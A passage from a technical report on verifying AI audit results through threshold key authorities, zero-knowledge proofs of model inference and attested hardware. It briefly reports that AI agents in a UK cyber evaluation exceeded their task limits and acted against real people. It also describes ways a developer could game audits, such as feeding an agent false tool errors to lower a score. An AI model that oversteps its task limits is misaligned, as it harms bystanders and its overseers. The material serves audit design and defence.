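No authority sees the complete master secret key, and any two of them together know nothing about the third's secrets. The auditor can also check each partial key, and so can tell which authority sent a false one. For example, the entries of A's public key are 2, 16, 12 and 18, whose product is 12 modulo 23, and A's partial key of 10 passes because $2^{10}$ is also 12 modulo 23. As in a ceremony, the last authority must not be able to choose a public key that cancels out the others, so each authority first proves that it knows its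 own secrets.

However, if any of the three authorities loses its secrets, nobody can make new keys. A threshold scheme avoids this by giving each authority one point on a random curve. With a quadratic curve, any three of five points determine the master secret, and any two reveal nothing about it.

The threshold balances secrecy against availability. Suppose each of five authorities has an independent 5% chance of a theft in some period, and a 5% chance of being out of service when the auditor needs a key. If a key takes all five, a thief almost never gets the master secret, but the auditor fails to get a key about 23% of the time. If any three are enough, each kind of failure has a probability of about 0.12%. These figures assume that the authorities fail independently, but five authorities that run the same software or answer to the same government could all fail together.

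Splitting the trapdoor for opening keys is harder because the authorities have to exchange messages for every key to jointly find a short matrix without revealing their shares. They also have to coordinate their random numbers so that two groups of three never issue different keys for the same function.

In multi-authority attribute-based encryption, each authority has its own area of responsibility. A developer could encrypt the failed transcripts so that a reader needs one key from a government office that checks security clearances and another from a body that accredits laboratories. Neither organisation can open the transcripts alone. The scheme has to tie both keys to one person, since otherwise a cleared official and an accredited tester could combine their keys to read the transcripts.

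### Auditors who make their own keys

Registered functional encryption has no master secret key. Each auditor makes a key pair and registers the public key together with a function $f$. A curator, who holds no secrets, compresses all the registrations into one short public key. The developer encrypts the record $x$ under this key. An auditor decrypts with their own secret key and a short public value from the curator, and learns only $f(x)$. The curator makes no random choices, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result.

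This protects the developer much better than a promise from the authority. The developer can read the list of registered functions first and refuse to encrypt if somebody has registered $f(x) = x$. Some trust is still needed, because the efficient schemes cover only simple functions such as weighted sums, and their parameters generally come from a setup with a trapdoor. The developer must also be sure that the public key is current.

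The bigger drawback is that a new registration does not open old ciphertexts. Accident investigators who wanted an unregistered figure would have to ask the developer to encrypt the record again, which removes one of the main advantages of functional encryption over a functional commitment.

### A public log of every key

An authority that keeps its master secret key can at least make its decisions visible. For each key, it adds an entry to a Merkle tree stating who requested the key, for which function and when, and publishes the new root. Anybody who saved an earlier root can check that the authority has only added entries. Peikert and colleagues intend opening keys to be public, so the log can contain those keys. A function key has to stay private, so its entry would contain only the function and a commitment to the key.

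Before encrypting a new record, a developer can use a few lines of linear algebra to search the log for keys that together reveal individual results. In the noisy scheme of Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis, each log entry could include the privacy loss from its key. Anyone could then check the authority's running total of that loss, but not whether the authority drew the noise honestly.

An authority can make a function key without logging it. A log is more useful when several authorities share the master secret and each honest one releases its partial key only for a logged request. Making an unlogged key then requires enough dishonest authorities to reach the threshold for a complete key. The log's operator could also show the developer and the public different versions, so independent witnesses should compare the log's roots and sign them.

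### Decisions that remain with people

Someone has to decide which properties an auditor may ask about, because a key for "the list of failed items" is as mathematically valid as a key for "at least 244 passes". A weighted average that looks harmless can also encode individual results, as the weights $(1, 2, 4, 8)$ did earlier. The authority can automatically enforce a written rule, such as allowing only the 1,024 threshold properties, but someone has to write the rule and change it when a new kind of test appears.

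The authority also has to know whom it is dealing with. A signature proves that the holder of some key made a request, but not that the holder works for the auditor. Ethereum's ceremony, for example, tried to discourage repeat contributions by admitting only people with a GitHub account or an Ethereum account with a minimum number of past transactions, which varied from 3 to 128. The Ethereum Foundation still advises against treating the contributors as a list of distinct people. In an audit, a person needs to check that a public key belongs to the named company, and the parties need a way to replace the key if someone steals the matching private key.

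Someone must also judge disputes. If two valid proofs show 240 and 250 passes for the same record, the scheme has failed, but the proofs don't show who is responsible. A developer may claim that a clerical error swapped the ones and zeros before the commitment, and a binding commitment will prevent the developer from correcting the committed record. After a flaw like Orchard's, someone would have to decide whether four years of audit results still count. The contract between developer and auditor should name in advance the person or body that will make these decisions, which need not be the organisation that issues keys.

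### Government institutes

A government AI institute has advantages as an authority. It can hold secrets on classified networks, does not depend on developers' fees, and often already tests the models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had also begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

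But the American institute is exposed to politics. In May it still had no permanent legal standing, and officials had pushed out a new director after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports. A government that can stop publication at short notice could also stop its institute from issuing keys, or order it to quietly use a master secret key.

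The US government's criteria are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the June order asked companies to offer the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by early August but did not publish it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure.

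TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the government does not have to broadcast information just because it is unclassified. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details could help attackers but argues that narrow restrictions would protect those details. It sees no reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model.

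Secret criteria would defeat the purpose of selective disclosure, because the public learns nothing from a proof that $f(x) = 1$ if it does not know $f$. The test items can stay secret behind a commitment, but the public needs at least a description of the suite and the pass mark.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more of its results. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute reported that the model had solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had expected to use the test for several months. The model it tested lacked the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result applies to a different configuration from the one customers use.

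The UK's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. Under voluntary agreements, it could issue keys but could not force a company to encrypt anything.

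An institute that tests dangerous models should keep its keys well away from them. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

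Several governments could share a master key, with a threshold high enough that no single country could read the records. This seems safer than giving the whole key to one institute, although allied governments may not be very independent of one another.

### Standards bodies, private auditors and rival companies

A standards body would make a better authority for commitments than for functional encryption. It is well suited to one-time work, such as publishing a parameter-generation procedure, inviting criticism for a year, and running a ceremony in public. Most standards bodies do not run a guarded service that answers requests every day. They have no direct interest in whether a particular model passes, but they work slowly, and companies with a stake in the outcome often help write the standards. Some are also not independent of government, such as CAISI, which belongs to NIST, the US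 standards institute.

Private auditors have more experience handling confidential client data, and demand for them may grow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which each company should work with an independent external auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for their tests. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors.

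The usual objection to private auditors is that they take money from the companies they audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper proposes that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly 10 to 50 million dollars each, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and those who work with only one company would have to rotate. It could also pay for an authority.

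Selective disclosure creates a further conflict if the auditor is also the authority, because an auditor who holds the master secret key can decrypt the results withheld from it. A private firm could therefore serve as the authority only for audits that another firm performs, and it would need rules against sharing information with that firm.

Rival AI companies are good candidates for a setup ceremony because each has a reason to prevent the others from forging results, and only one company has to delete its secret to protect everyone. But the companies share an interest in making the whole industry look safe, so the auditor and some outside groups should also take part. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit administer their fund, partly because competition law may restrict rivals that pool resources. An independent nonprofit could administer the ceremony too.

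Rivals are much worse holders of a master secret key, because they would like to know where a competitor's model fails and could delay its audit by refusing to issue partial keys. To stop the other holders from reading its record, the developer could insist on holding one share and requiring every share for each function key. But the developer could then veto any question, including those that investigators ask after an accident.

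## Showing that the committed model produced the results

A developer can commit to invented scores, and the commitment will still open correctly. The proof that the first suite has at least 244 passes will also be valid. An honest authority can't prevent this, because the record was false from the start. To rule it out, the developer has to connect the record to the committed weights, either by giving a zero-knowledge proof that the model computed these answers or by running the tests on attested hardware, a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran and on what data.

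### Turning a forward pass into whole-number arithmetic

A language model chooses its next token in a forward pass. It turns every token of the text so far into a list of numbers, sends the lists through dozens of layers, and ends with a score for each token in its vocabulary. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Ordinary software uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of the additions can slightly change the result. Proof systems need exact equations and work in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a prime $p$.

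The usual translation is to multiply every number by a public scale and round it. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 0.707 and 1.52 become 707 and 1,520. Their product, 1,074,640, has a scale of a million, so the developer divides by 1,000 and rounds to 1,075. To prove the rounding, the developer shows that

$$1{,}074{,}640 + 500 = 1{,}000 \cdot 1{,}075 + 140$$

and that the remainder, 140, lies between 0 and 999. Without the condition on the remainder, the developer could claim any rounded value and choose a remainder to fit.

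*Sable* uses a prime $p$ of about $2^{31}$, since numbers of that size fit in one machine word and make proofs faster. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach $2^{29}$, and a total above $p$ would wrap around. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 are the same number, so a developer could use 3 in place of a true result of 100 and every equation would still hold. The developer therefore has to prove at each step that the numbers stay small enough to avoid this. In one test of the software, a forged step passed once the testers removed such a bound.

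### Checking a long sum with a few random questions

To check a matrix product by recomputing it, the auditor would need the secret weights and would have to do as much work as running the model. The sumcheck protocol avoids both. Suppose one entry of a product is the sum of the activations $(2, 1, 3, 4)$, each multiplied by the corresponding weight in $(1, 5, 2, 3)$, which is $2 + 5 + 6 + 12 = 25$. The developer has committed to both lists, and all arithmetic is modulo 97.

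1. The developer blends the two halves of each list, taking $1 - X$ times the first half plus $X$ times the second. The activations become $(2 + X,\ 1 + 3X)$ and the weights $(1 + X,\ 5 - 2X)$. The developer multiplies matching entries, adds them up, and sends the result, $g(X) = 7 + 16X - 5X^2$.
2. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 18 = 25$, then picks a random number, say 10. The developer now has to show that the blended lists at $X = 10$ give $g(10)$, which is 55 modulo 97.
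3. The lists are now half as long, $(12, 31)$ and $(11, -15)$. The developer blends them again and sends $h(X) = 35 - 6X - 9X^2$. The auditor checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 35 + 20 = 55$ and picks another random number, say 4.
4. Each list has shrunk to a single number, 88 for the activations and 4 for the weights. The auditor checks that $88 \cdot 4$ equals $h(4)$, which is 61 modulo 97.

The developer can prove 88 and 4 with the linear functional commitments described earlier, because both are weighted sums of the original lists. A developer who claimed 26 would have to send a wrong polynomial in step 1. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the auditor's random number would almost certainly lead to another false claim, and the last check would fail. The chance of missing a false claim is higher in this example, where the auditor picks from only 97 numbers, than in *Sable*,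 whose sumchecks draw from about $2^{124}$. A list of 4,096 entries takes only 12 rounds.

To check a whole matrix, the auditor first picks a random combination of its rows and columns, which reduces a claim about millions of entries to a claim about one number. The auditor then uses sumcheck to verify that number.

The protocol as described reveals the number 4, a combination of the secret weights, to the auditor. A zero-knowledge version hides such values with random masks. Leaving out the masks makes a system simpler, but each proof then reveals a little information about the model.

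### Looking up what polynomials cannot express

Between the matrix products, the model uses functions that are not polynomials. The most expensive one to prove is softmax, which turns a list of scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots}$$

The developer and auditor agree on a public table of inputs and rounded outputs of the exponential function, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears there. A popular method turns the claim into a sum of fractions. If the developer used the table entries 3, 5 and 3, then

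$$\frac{1}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-5} + \frac{1}{Z-3} = \frac{2}{Z-3} + \frac{1}{Z-5}.$$

The left side sums over the values that the developer used, and the right side sums over the table, with a count for each entry. If the developer used the value 6 and it was not in the table, the left side would include a term $1/(Z-6)$ with no matching term on the right. The two sides would then differ at nearly every $Z$, so the auditor would almost certainly detect the mismatch by testing them at a random $Z$.

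This method would miss a false entry that a developer used exactly $p$ times, because adding the same fraction $p$ times gives zero modulo $p$. A long text can require enough lookups to make this possible. One of *Sable*'s proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model contains about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times $p$, so the system checks them in batches of about a billion, too few for any entry to be used $p$ times.

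### From proofs of training to proofs of evaluation

Early systems could handle only small models. ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) works in two phases. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Later the auditor names an audit function, and the developer proves the function's output on the committed data and weights. The first phase is the slower one. *zkLLMPoT* lists a time of 328 seconds per training step for an image network with 3.5 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 38 days, though a proof is only 9 kilobytes and takes 6 milliseconds to check.

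The *zkLLMPoT* protocol covers one forward pass and leaves out training, since an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves may not need to know how it was trained.

1. The auditor fixes a score to compute and a range of acceptable values. The developer turns the model's architecture and the score into equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them, too late for the developer to train on them.
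4. The developer runs the model, computes the score $v$, and commits to $v$ and to the numbers that pass between the layers.
5. Starting from the last layer, the developer uses sumchecks and lookups to reduce a claim about the layer's output to a claim about its input and a claim about its weights. It repeats this down to the first layer.
6. The auditor checks that the claims link up, so that the input claim of each layer is the output claim of the layer below.
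7. The developer opens its commitments at the few points where claims remain. The auditor computes everything that depends only on the test texts and the public tables.
8. The auditor accepts if every check passes and $v$ lies in the agreed range.

The default score is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given text. For the hazardous-request suite, the auditor could send 256 requests, each followed by a refusal, and check that the model assigns the refusals a high probability. This score does not measure how many requests the model would refuse. A model might score badly because it refuses in different words, or it might assign the auditor's refusal a fairly high probability and still help one time in ten. The method does suit selective disclosure in that the auditor learns only the total score and sees neither the score of any item nor any hazardous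 answer.

*zkLLMPoT* gives estimated proving times for 512-token texts of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time in the smaller models. The team timed each kind of operation separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, estimated some times from curves, and added them up according to each model's size. They did not run a trained model through the whole protocol. The totals are good evidence of how proving time grows, but a complete proof may well take longer.

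### Complete proofs for large models

Two systems from the autumn of 2026 produce complete proofs for large models. *Sable* uses one graphics card to prove the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. About 16 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for each token.

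| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB per text |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | 21 seconds on one thread |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What one proof covers | Every token of the reply and the rule for stopping | By default, one token |

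Both systems replace the ordinary model with a slightly different integer version, so neither proves what the ordinary model did. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scores 1.4 points lower on a broad multiple-choice exam and 0.6 points lower on school mathematics. The change was easier to see with a newer model, Qwen3-32B, whose integer version began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the ordinary model. Rounding could also change how often a model refuses hazardous requests. The developer can avoid this discrepancy by serving the integer version to customers as well. *Sable* includes software for this, which generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version under heavy load.

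*Sable*'s lack of masks matters more to a company with secret weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. With one proof per transcript, an auditor could recover the model after 19 audits the size of the running example, so for now the system suits open models.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and the developer has to replace the commitment after about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that timing could leak information about the weights, because the time it takes to make a proof could depend on them. A developer could reduce this risk by sending all the proofs together at a fixed time.

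An auditor has to check what a FlashProve proof covers, because by default it shows only that one token is the integer model's most likely continuation of the text before it. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but not for a written refusal. An optional mode covers every token of a reply, but it has to accept some tokens that are not the integer model's first choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Accepting other tokens helps an honest provider, but if several are acceptable at each position of a long reply, a dishonest developer can search for an acceptable sequence that ends in a refusal.

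An auditor can close that gap by having the integer model generate the answers and requiring it to pick its most likely token at every step. Many tests, though, draw tokens at random, as customers' software usually does. FlashProve cannot check random draws, but *Sable* can, because it derives them from a seed that includes a value chosen by the person querying the model. In an audit, the auditor would supply that value after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer cannot try many seeds and report the most favorable result. FlashProve also cannot detect when a reply has been cut short, so someone could remove the hazardous half of an answer that starts with a warning.

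Song is trying to produce proofs for the model as customers use it, with floating-point arithmetic and random draws. In calibration runs on five models, the system's checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. So far, a proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters takes seven and a half minutes on a graphics card, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is still missing. If this approach works for large models, it will remove the difference between the audited model and the one on sale.

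### The cost of proving the running example

Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, as long as the texts are short. By *Sable*'s calculation, FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on an H100, a common data-centre processor. Suppose the developer's model has 30 billion active parameters and each test transcript has 1,024 tokens. One transcript then takes

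$$0.56 \times 10^{-12} \cdot 30 \times 10^{9} \cdot 1{,}024 \approx 17 \text{ seconds},$$

and all 1,024 transcripts take about five hours. The hazardous-request suite alone takes an hour and a quarter. Even at 10 dollars an hour for the processor, the full set would cost about 50 dollars, a trivial amount next to the 300,000 dollars or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited kind of audit. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need about two days, or an hour on 50 processors.

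Infobae reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as widely used software does for the same texts. No company would accept that overhead for every customer request, but an audit incurs it only once.

Many papers still describe such proofs as infeasible, based on older figures. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a cheaper statistical check, estimates that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. This was probably too pessimistic even then. The largest proof by zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. Multiplying 986 and 803 seconds by 2,000 gives 22.8 and 18.6 days, which suggests that *TopLoc* counted both times for every token. Although a model has to write its reply one token at a time, the developer can prove the finished text in a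 single forward pass over all positions.

Other figures are out of date. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 preprint reports that a proof takes 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the preprint describes no experimental set-up. At that speed, the 1,024 transcripts would take five years. VerInf, another earlier system, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

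### Linking the transcripts to the committed record

A set of valid proofs does not by itself give the auditor $f(x)$. In both FlashProve and *Sable*, checking a proof requires knowing the prompt and the reply. An auditor who received 256 such proofs could therefore read every hazardous answer and list the failures, which the developer wanted to avoid.

To keep the transcripts secret, the developer would have to prove in a single statement that it knows transcripts which the committed model produced from the agreed test items, that the agreed grading rule turns them into the bits of the committed record $x$, and that at least 244 of the first 256 bits are 1. The last part takes only the 261 equations given earlier. Committing to the transcripts inside the proof would also be fast. At 4 bytes per token, the 1,024 transcripts fill 65,536 blocks of 64 bytes, and *Sable*'s component for proving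 hashes handles that many in 0.16 seconds. Proving the model's computation, the most demanding part, already works, but software that joins the pieces and hides everything in between is still missing.

Grading a multiple-choice question only requires comparing two letters. For written answers, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, in which case the developer must also commit to the grader and prove that it ran correctly. A grader of the same size that reads the whole transcript would roughly double the computation. Its verdict can be a single token, "pass" or "fail", which fits FlashProve's default of proving one token per text. When people grade the answers, no proof can show that they judged well, so they can at most sign their verdicts.

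Safety filters can determine the result of the hazardous-request suite, so the developer would have to prove the filters' decisions too. This is not hard in principle, because filters are usually much smaller models.

### Long agentic tests

Proofs are harder to produce for tests of AI agents, because an agent that spends hours on a software task can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the work for this step, called attention, grows with the square of the text's length. *Sable* needed 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove a single text of 16,384. A simple curve fitted to these two times suggests that attention takes about half the proving time at the longer length. By the same curve, one transcript of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours, almost 90% of it for attention, and a set of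 1,024 would take one graphics card five and a half months. A large company has enough processors to do that in a day. Memory is a more immediate limit, since *Sable*'s card ran out of it in a trial with about 32,000 tokens.

An agent also uses tools to run commands and read web pages, and the results become part of its next prompt. The proof would show that the model responded correctly to those results, but not where they came from. A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and could get one by feeding the agent false error messages until it gives up. The proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the auditor could run the tools on its own servers and sign each result.

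### Who offers such proofs

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would help companies notice tampering by their own staff. The products are not ready, though. Ticong reports that FlashProve's public code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's post on the system does mention tools for auditors and regulators among the uses.

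In August 2026, the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding, along with test results that it labels alpha. Its system handles texts of up to about 16,000 tokens and proves 53 to 77 tokens per second. Attestable has not published its code, so an auditor cannot yet examine what its proofs establish.

FlashProve offers stronger assurance because its team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference checker whose correctness Lean guarantees. The fast checker gave the same result as the reference checker on every test proof. But Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. An auditor with a few hundred proofs to check can reduce this risk by using the slow checker.

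### Running the tests on attested hardware

Attested hardware replaces the mathematics with a signature from a processor that, ideally, the developer cannot interfere with. An audit of the running example would go as follows.

1. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the software as it loads, from the start-up code to the evaluation program. The evaluation program then hashes the weights and the test items. Together these hashes, called measurements, identify everything that will affect the result.
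2. **Isolated run.** The model answers the 1,024 items in memory that the processor encrypts, so that the machine's owner and other programs cannot read or change it. The evaluation program grades the answers and computes $f(x)$.
3. **Signed report.** The processor signs the measurements, the result and a random number that the auditor has just sent. It uses a private key that goes back to the chip's manufacture.
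4. **Check.** The auditor verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate. It compares the software's measurement with the hash of a program it has read and built itself, and the hash of the weights with the developer's commitment. The random number shows that the report is new.

The auditor has to read the evaluation program, because the hardware would sign a genuine report even for a program that opens a file of invented scores and counts the 1s. The weights the program loads also have to match the commitment. If the developer published a salted hash of the weights, the program needs the salt to recompute the hash.

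In return, the auditor gets evidence about the real model. The processor can run the model in floating-point arithmetic, with random sampling and long texts, and the same isolated memory can hold the filters, the hidden instructions and the grader. Agents' tools can run there too, if they do not need the internet. The extra work is mainly encrypting data as it moves between chips, which typically adds a few percent to a large model's running time on recent data-centre processors. In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of such an audit, called *Attestable Audits*, and tested it on Llama 3.1 with standard benchmarks.

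Hardware can also keep the auditor's test items secret. The isolated program creates a key pair and includes the public key in a signed report. The auditor encrypts the test items with that key, the developer loads the weights, and neither side sees what the other put in. A zero-knowledge proof cannot keep the test items secret in practice, because the developer makes the proof and has to know the items to do so. The auditor then needs a new private test for the next audit.

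Large developers have reasons besides audits to want this technology. Anthropic has described a design for "confidential inference", which would use trusted hardware to protect customers' data and its own model weights, though it calls the work an early sketch. A developer that built such a system for security could also use it for audits at little extra cost.

### The chip maker as an authority

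The auditor's guarantee now depends on the chip maker, which takes over the role of the authority. Whoever controls the maker's signing keys can certify a processor that does not exist and sign any report in its name, including "at least 244 passes" for a model that nobody ran. A government could order the maker to do this, and a thief who copied the keys could do it without the maker's knowledge. The maker also decides which versions of its start-up code still count as secure, so an update can make an old report worthless or keep a machine out of an audit. Setup ceremonies, which spread trust in a commitment scheme over many people, do not help here because each chip comes from one factory.

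Although the maker has no obvious interest in whether a particular model passes, it sells processors to the developer, perhaps for billions of dollars a year, and may own part of the developer. Brundage and colleagues would be unlikely to accept an auditor with such ties.

In an AI audit, the developer normally has physical possession of the machine that runs the test, which gives it more ways to attack the machine than a network intruder would have. Running the test in a neutral data centre would be safer, but the developer would then have to send an encrypted copy of its weights there.

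If an attacker breaks the hardware's isolation, the developer's weights may leak and the auditor can no longer rely on the result. A flaw in a proof system or its software would usually let developers prove false statements, but the weights would stay secret unless the flaw was in the masking.

### Choosing between proofs and hardware

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 70 to 95 times an ordinary run, for FlashProve | Typically a few percent |
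| Model that the result is about | An integer version, with short texts | The model in use, with its filters, tools and grader |
| What protects the weights | Mathematics, though the architecture is public | The chip's isolation, which can hide the architecture too |
| Auditor's test items | The developer sees them | Can stay hidden from the developer |
| Whom the auditor must trust | The designers and programmers of the proof system | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine, and the authors of the evaluation program |

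FlashProve and *Sable* rely on hash functions and need no authority, so an auditor who doubts every outside party should prefer a proof to hardware. This could apply to rival governments, since neither would trust a chip made in the other's country. But the auditor would have to accept a narrow test, such as short questions put to the integer version of a model. Of the two methods, only hardware could work today for the tests that safety evaluators care about most, which involve long agentic tasks and private questions.

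An audit can also combine attested hardware with proofs. The developer runs all the tests on the attested hardware, and the auditor then picks 50 of the 256 hazardous requests at random and asks for a proof of each answer. At 17 seconds each, the proofs take about 14 minutes. If the developer had forged the hardware report and turned 12 failures into passes, the auditor would have about a 93% chance of catching it, as with the spot checks of a Merkle tree. This works only if the hardware ran the integer version of the model. Otherwise genuine answers would often fail the check too, as the 192 floating-point replies did.

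## What a revealed property shows and what it leaks

Suppose the auditor has verified every proof and so knows that the committed model produced the transcripts and that at least 244 of the 256 hazardous-request results are passes. Customers and regulators care about the millions of answers the model will give later. How much the 256 results reveal about those later answers depends on how the auditor chose the test items and on what other results the developer could have shown instead.

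### Committing before the test

A developer who knows the test items before finalizing the model can prepare for them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* shows that a model's certified score on test data the developer already knew can be far higher than its score on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes the paper examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because they allow public test data or do not specify when the developer sees it.

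The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but each proof covers only one fixed set of items. The paper's security definition covers the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the auditor draws items, and it uses three versions of the agreed property. $F(h)$ is what the auditor wants to know, such as whether the model $h$ fails on at most a share $t$ of all requests in $\mathcal{D}$. $f(h, S)$ is what the auditor can check on a finite sample $S$. $\tilde F(h)$ is a slightly weaker form of $F$, needed because a sample can mislead. A secure protocol meets four conditions.

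1. Completeness: an honest developer whose model satisfies $F$ passes, except with small probability.
2. Binding: no developer can feasibly change the model after committing to it.
3. Zero knowledge: an honest run reveals nothing about the model beyond the fact that it satisfies $F$.
4. Relaxed soundness: a developer who passes has committed to a model that satisfies $\tilde F$, except with small probability, even if the developer cheats.

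The paper's template for meeting them is called commit-sample-prove. The developer commits to the model before the auditor draws $n$ items independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and sends them. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model satisfies $f$ on those items. *zkLLMPoT* uses the same order.

For failure rates, the auditor accepts if the rate in the sample is at most $t + \delta$. The probability of failing a model whose true rate is at most $t$ is no more than $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, and the same bound applies to passing a model whose true rate is above $t + 2\delta$. With $n = 10{,}000$ items and a $\delta$ of 2 percentage points, the bound is below 0.001. With 256 items, $\delta$ would have to be about 12 points to keep the bound near 0.001.

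The developer has seen the items by the end of the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model. The paper mentions two alternatives. Secure multi-party computation could hide the items during the audit, but it is very slow for large models. The auditor could also test continuously on real users' requests, which are always fresh, but only after release. Attested hardware, which can keep the items hidden while the model answers them, looks more practical than either.

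The template covers only properties that involve test data. If the agreed property is that the developer trained the model with a certain privacy-protecting method, fresh items do not help, because the developer chooses the training data.

### How much 256 answers can support

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a random sample is likely to mislead. If the model's true pass rate over $\mathcal{D}$ is $p$, the rate in a sample of $n$ independent items exceeds $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives the margin

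$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For 256 items the margin is 7.6 points, so a model that passes 244 of them, or 95.3%, has a true pass rate of at least about 87.7%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 items the margin falls to 1.2 points. These margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious when the pass rate is near 100%. An exact calculation for 244 passes gives a lower bound of about 92.5%, which still means the model might help with one hazardous request in 13.

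Chance also affects honest developers. A model needs a true pass rate of about 97% to reach 244 passes in 19 audits out of 20. More items would help, but someone has to supply them, and proofs for 10,000 transcripts would take one data-centre processor about two days at the 17 seconds per transcript estimated earlier.

These figures assume that the auditor draws every item independently. But test writers often write several items on one topic, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. If the auditor draws 32 topics at random and writes eight items on each, Hoeffding's inequality safely applies only to the 32 topic averages, which gives a margin of 21.6 points.

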